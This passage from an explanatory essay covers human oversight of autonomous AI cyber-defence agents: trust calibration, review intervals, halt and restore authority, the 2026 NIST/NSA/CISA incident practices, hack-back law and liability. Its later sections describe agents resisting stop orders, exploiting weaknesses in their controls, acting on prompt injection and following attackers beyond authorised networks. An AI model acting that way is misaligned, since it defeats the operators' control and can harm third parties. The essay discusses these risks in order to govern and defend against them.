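People can also trust a machine too little. Someone who has seen many false alarms may stop investigating alarms, including real ones. Antipov cites a February 2026 survey of 1,450 security professionals by Vectra AI, which sells threat detection. Respondents reported receiving nearly 3,000 alerts a day on average and leaving 63 percent of them unhandled. These figures are respondents' estimates, and Vectra AI benefits if analysts seem unable to cope. Analysts may also have good reason to skip some alerts, as the Illinois research centre's records suggested.

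In a 1997 paper, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who studied how people work with machines, called excessive reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". The same analyst can do both. Accepting an all-clear and dismissing an alarm each save work, so a tired analyst may do whichever ends the case sooner. A bad experience can also push an operator from one to the other. An operator who has spent a night reconnecting laptops may be too quick to switch the defender off the next time it detects ransomware.

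### Matching trust to reliability

Supervisors should rely on a defender as much as its record in similar cases justifies. A single accuracy figure can mislead them. Suppose 97 percent of a defender's 900 containments on ordinary days are right, but only 40 percent of its 100 containments during maintenance are. Its overall accuracy is 91 percent. An operator who knows only that figure will trust the defender far too much during maintenance and slightly too little the rest of the time.

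Accurate figures may not be enough, since Bono's analysts had them for each type of verdict. Practice with mistakes could help. Some airports insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage so that screeners regularly have something to find, and then tell them the weapon was not real. A security team could likewise plant a few false verdicts among its defender's proposals, provided none can take effect.

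Staff also have to regain trust in a defensive system after it makes a real mistake. In a review of this problem, four researchers at the US Army Cyber Institute report that people forgive human mistakes much more readily than machine mistakes, and that the usual ways of repairing trust between colleagues are far less effective for AI (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026, *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*). An operator might do better to show staff evidence that the system has been fixed, such as the results of running the corrected version on the event it had misjudged.

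Another difficulty is deciding how often people should check what the defender has done. If they check every action, the speed advantage disappears, and if they check too seldom, errors accumulate. Dotterrer and colleagues regard the right frequency as an open problem. A simple model gives a starting point. Suppose that a fault occurs once a month and makes the defender isolate 20 healthy laptops an hour, at $500 each, until someone notices. With a check every T hours, the fault runs for an average of T/2 hours and costs $5,000 × T. If each check costs $50 of an analyst's time, a month of 720 hours requires 720/T checks, so

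monthly cost = 5,000 × T + 36,000 / T

The monthly cost is lowest, at about $27,000, when T is the square root of 36,000 / 5,000, or about 2.7 hours. Limiting the defender to five isolations an hour would double the best interval between checks to 5.4 hours and halve the monthly cost. The model assumes that every check reveals the fault, which is optimistic if the person checking tends to accept the defender's verdicts.

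Dotterrer and colleagues suggest that agents could flag the decisions they are least sure of for human review. This depends on the agents' confidence being lower when they are more likely to be wrong. In Canale's tests, several small models stated 90 percent confidence in every answer, so they would not have flagged any for review.

### What explanations add

An explanation can help a supervisor predict a defender's behaviour and correct its mistakes. Defenders trained by reinforcement learning are hard to explain because the rules they learn are stored as numbers in a neural network. Researchers have tried identifying which inputs influenced a decision, using a reward that people can read, and having a language model describe what the defender is doing. Dotterrer and colleagues report that nobody has validated any of these methods in working defences.

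Too much explanation from a defensive system can overload the person reading it. Research suggests that explanations increase trust only when operators find them relevant to their own decisions, and that they work best when they include the system's confidence. They should also arrive through the channels the team already uses, because an analyst coordinating a response by radio may miss a message in a separate window.

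Increasing trust is a poor goal if the explanation is wrong. Bono's false explanations were plausible enough that nearly half of the analysts accepted the accompanying verdicts. Antipov argues that an AI investigator should supply the sequence of events, the original records and a list of what it could not establish. For example, if a server has stopped sending logs, finding no suspicious connection in them is not evidence of safety. Even the sequence of events can be wrong if the clocks on two machines are out of sync.

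An analyst can check a specific explanation much more easily than a general one. If the system reports only "Suspicious encryption activity, high confidence", the analyst can do little except agree. An analyst who reads "This server rewrote 4,000 files in three minutes, and the maintenance calendar was unavailable" knows to check the calendar.

### Who may authorise, halt and restore

Antipov would let an AI investigate freely within the powers it has been given, but would put stricter limits on its power to block systems, remove people's access and close investigations. To set these limits, a company has to know what each machine does, who is responsible for it and what would fail if it stopped. He expects many companies to discover that they do not know these things. The following division of authority is one reasonable arrangement.

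| Decision | Who makes it | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| Allow an automatic response | The manager responsible for the affected system, advised by the security team | The cost of a mistake and a tested way to undo it |
| Halt new responses | Any operator on duty | Proof of identity |
| Undo a response | A security analyst, after consulting the system's owner | Evidence about whether the attack is real |
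| Resume automatic operation | Two people, including one from outside the team that runs the defender | The cause of the fault and a successful test of the repair |

The security team should not be the only group that authorises automatic responses, because it may be blamed for a successful intrusion while another department bears the losses from a stopped server. The authorisation should also lapse when the vendor changes the model or the company changes the system that the model protects. Otherwise, a manager's approval of one defender may carry over to a quite different one.

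Halting the defender should be easier than resuming its operation. An unnecessary halt leaves the company less protected for a while, but resuming too early can repeat the original damage across many machines. The order to halt also needs a channel that the defender cannot close and an intruder cannot easily use. If an outside firm runs the defender, the contract should specify who is on call overnight and whether that person can act without calling someone else.

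### The official practices of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards institute (NIST), NSA and CISA, sets out what organisations should do when highly capable AI agents act outside their instructions. The three agencies call such systems "super intelligence". The ten practices are voluntary and meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say they may also apply to those who use such agents.

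| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; staff readiness |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; testing and securing the monitors |
| Respond | Preserving and analysing evidence; shutting down undesired activity |
| Recover | Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying government; informing the public |

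An organisation that uses a defensive agent should give it only the access its task requires, state the limits of the task clearly, and restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible. It should write a policy that matches responses to particular scenarios, build ways to stop the agent quickly, and rehearse using them. It should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in its controls, and record near misses as well as incidents.

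The agencies recommend enforcing the policy with automated infrastructure, which would itself be a defensive system that watches AI agents and could also raise false alarms. If it stopped an agent defending a company's network because the agent had made an unusual but permitted connection, the company could lose that protection in the middle of a real attack. Testing the monitors is therefore as important as having them.

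The definition of a "control incident" leaves out much of what can go wrong with a defender. It requires significant uninstructed actions that break the limits the operator has set on the task or on human oversight. A defender that resisted a genuine order to stop would plainly qualify. An ordinary false alarm usually would not, because a defender that isolates a healthy server within its permissions has broken no limit. The agencies also treat actions caused by an outsider's prompt injection as instructed, so they don't consider prompt injection the primary cause of a control incident. In its press release, NSA (2026) uses a looser definition that covers significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent, which might include the mistaken isolation. A company that adopts the practices for its defender should write a definition that includes all these cases.

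Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices do include coordination with affected parties and a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But they are voluntary, so if someone else's agent damages a company's systems, the company cannot use them to demand information or compensation.

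### The legal edge of the network

An owner has wide freedom to block connections and isolate machines on its own network, but the law is much stricter about actions outside it. *Cyber Autonomy* (2020) distinguishes autonomous defence from "hack-back", in which a system breaks into the apparent source of an attack to limit or end it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 both prohibit unauthorised access to other people's computers, and neither has a general exception for victims who hack back.

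The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 set a similar limit. It authorised companies to take defensive measures on their own systems, and on other people's with the owners' consent. It excluded measures that gave unauthorised access to a third party's system or substantially harmed it. Bills introduced in 2017 and 2019 would have given some victims limited permission to act beyond their own networks, but Congress did not pass them.

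The aim of a response makes little difference to whether it is authorised. Suppose a defender finds that thieves have stored a stolen customer database on a hospital's compromised server. Logging in to delete the copy would protect the customers, but it would still be unauthorised access. The defender could also delete evidence or the wrong file. The defender's owner should contact the hospital or the police, who may be able to get a court's permission. In 2021, for example, the FBI used a court order to remove hackers' remote-access programs from hundreds of American computers.

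A planning agent instructed to contain an intrusion wherever it leads may be worse than a lawyer at identifying this boundary. The approved list of network connections in the October practices would help, because it prevents an agent from following an attacker out of the network even if the agent concludes that it is authorized to do so.

Governments have more freedom than companies to retaliate. Under international law, a state may take proportionate countermeasures against another state that has wronged it. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that set out these rules in 2001, noted that a state that acts on its own assessment does so at its own risk. If an automatic system retaliated against the wrong country, the state that deployed it would itself have committed a wrong, even if convincing forged evidence had pointed to that country.

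### Who answers for the harm

A defender cannot pay compensation or stand trial, so people and organisations have to answer for what it does. Kang and colleagues warn of gaps in responsibility between those who deploy a defender, those who supervise it, its vendor, and the firms that manage the service or supply the infrastructure. Suppose a vendor's update makes a defender disconnect a hospital's laboratory server. The hospital had enabled automatic isolation, an outside firm ignored the first warnings, and a cloud company's fault delayed the repair. Each of the four could truthfully point to another's mistake.

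Contracts settle some of these disputes in advance, often in the vendor's favour. After the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions of dollars. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let it pursue claims including gross negligence and computer trespass, but did not decide who was to blame. A customer should assume that it may have to bear most of the cost of a defender's mistakes.

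Military use raises harder questions. Dotterrer and colleagues identify three gaps in the governance of autonomous agents: who is responsible for what an agent does, how to keep a response proportionate at machine speed, and how to comply with legal standards written for human reasoning. The law of armed conflict, for example, requires a judgement about whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. If nobody makes that judgement at the time, somebody must have made it beforehand, for situations they had to anticipate. American executive orders have encouraged the use of AI in cyber defence, but Dotterrer and colleagues say the orders have produced no new laws, policies or authorities for its use in cyber operations.

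The paper cites research suggesting that AI can sometimes follow the spirit of the law without a human in the loop and might reduce the errors people make under stress, and it does not conclude that a person must approve every action. It is based on three months of discussion among four researchers at a military institute, so it identifies problems without measuring how common they are. It recommends building on existing frameworks, such as NIST's guidance on managing AI risk and the European Union's AI Act, and developing national rules before international ones.

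They also see a circular problem in which organisations delay using agents they do not trust, regulators therefore lack the experience to write good rules, and the lack of rules gives organisations another reason to delay. Attackers do not wait, so defenders are under pressure to adopt systems that nobody has worked out how to govern. Before a company turns on an automatic response, it can break part of the circle on its own by naming the person who will answer for that response. That person should be able to refuse permission. A junior analyst who approves 200 containments a night, with seconds for each, should not take the blame for a risk that senior managers chose to accept.
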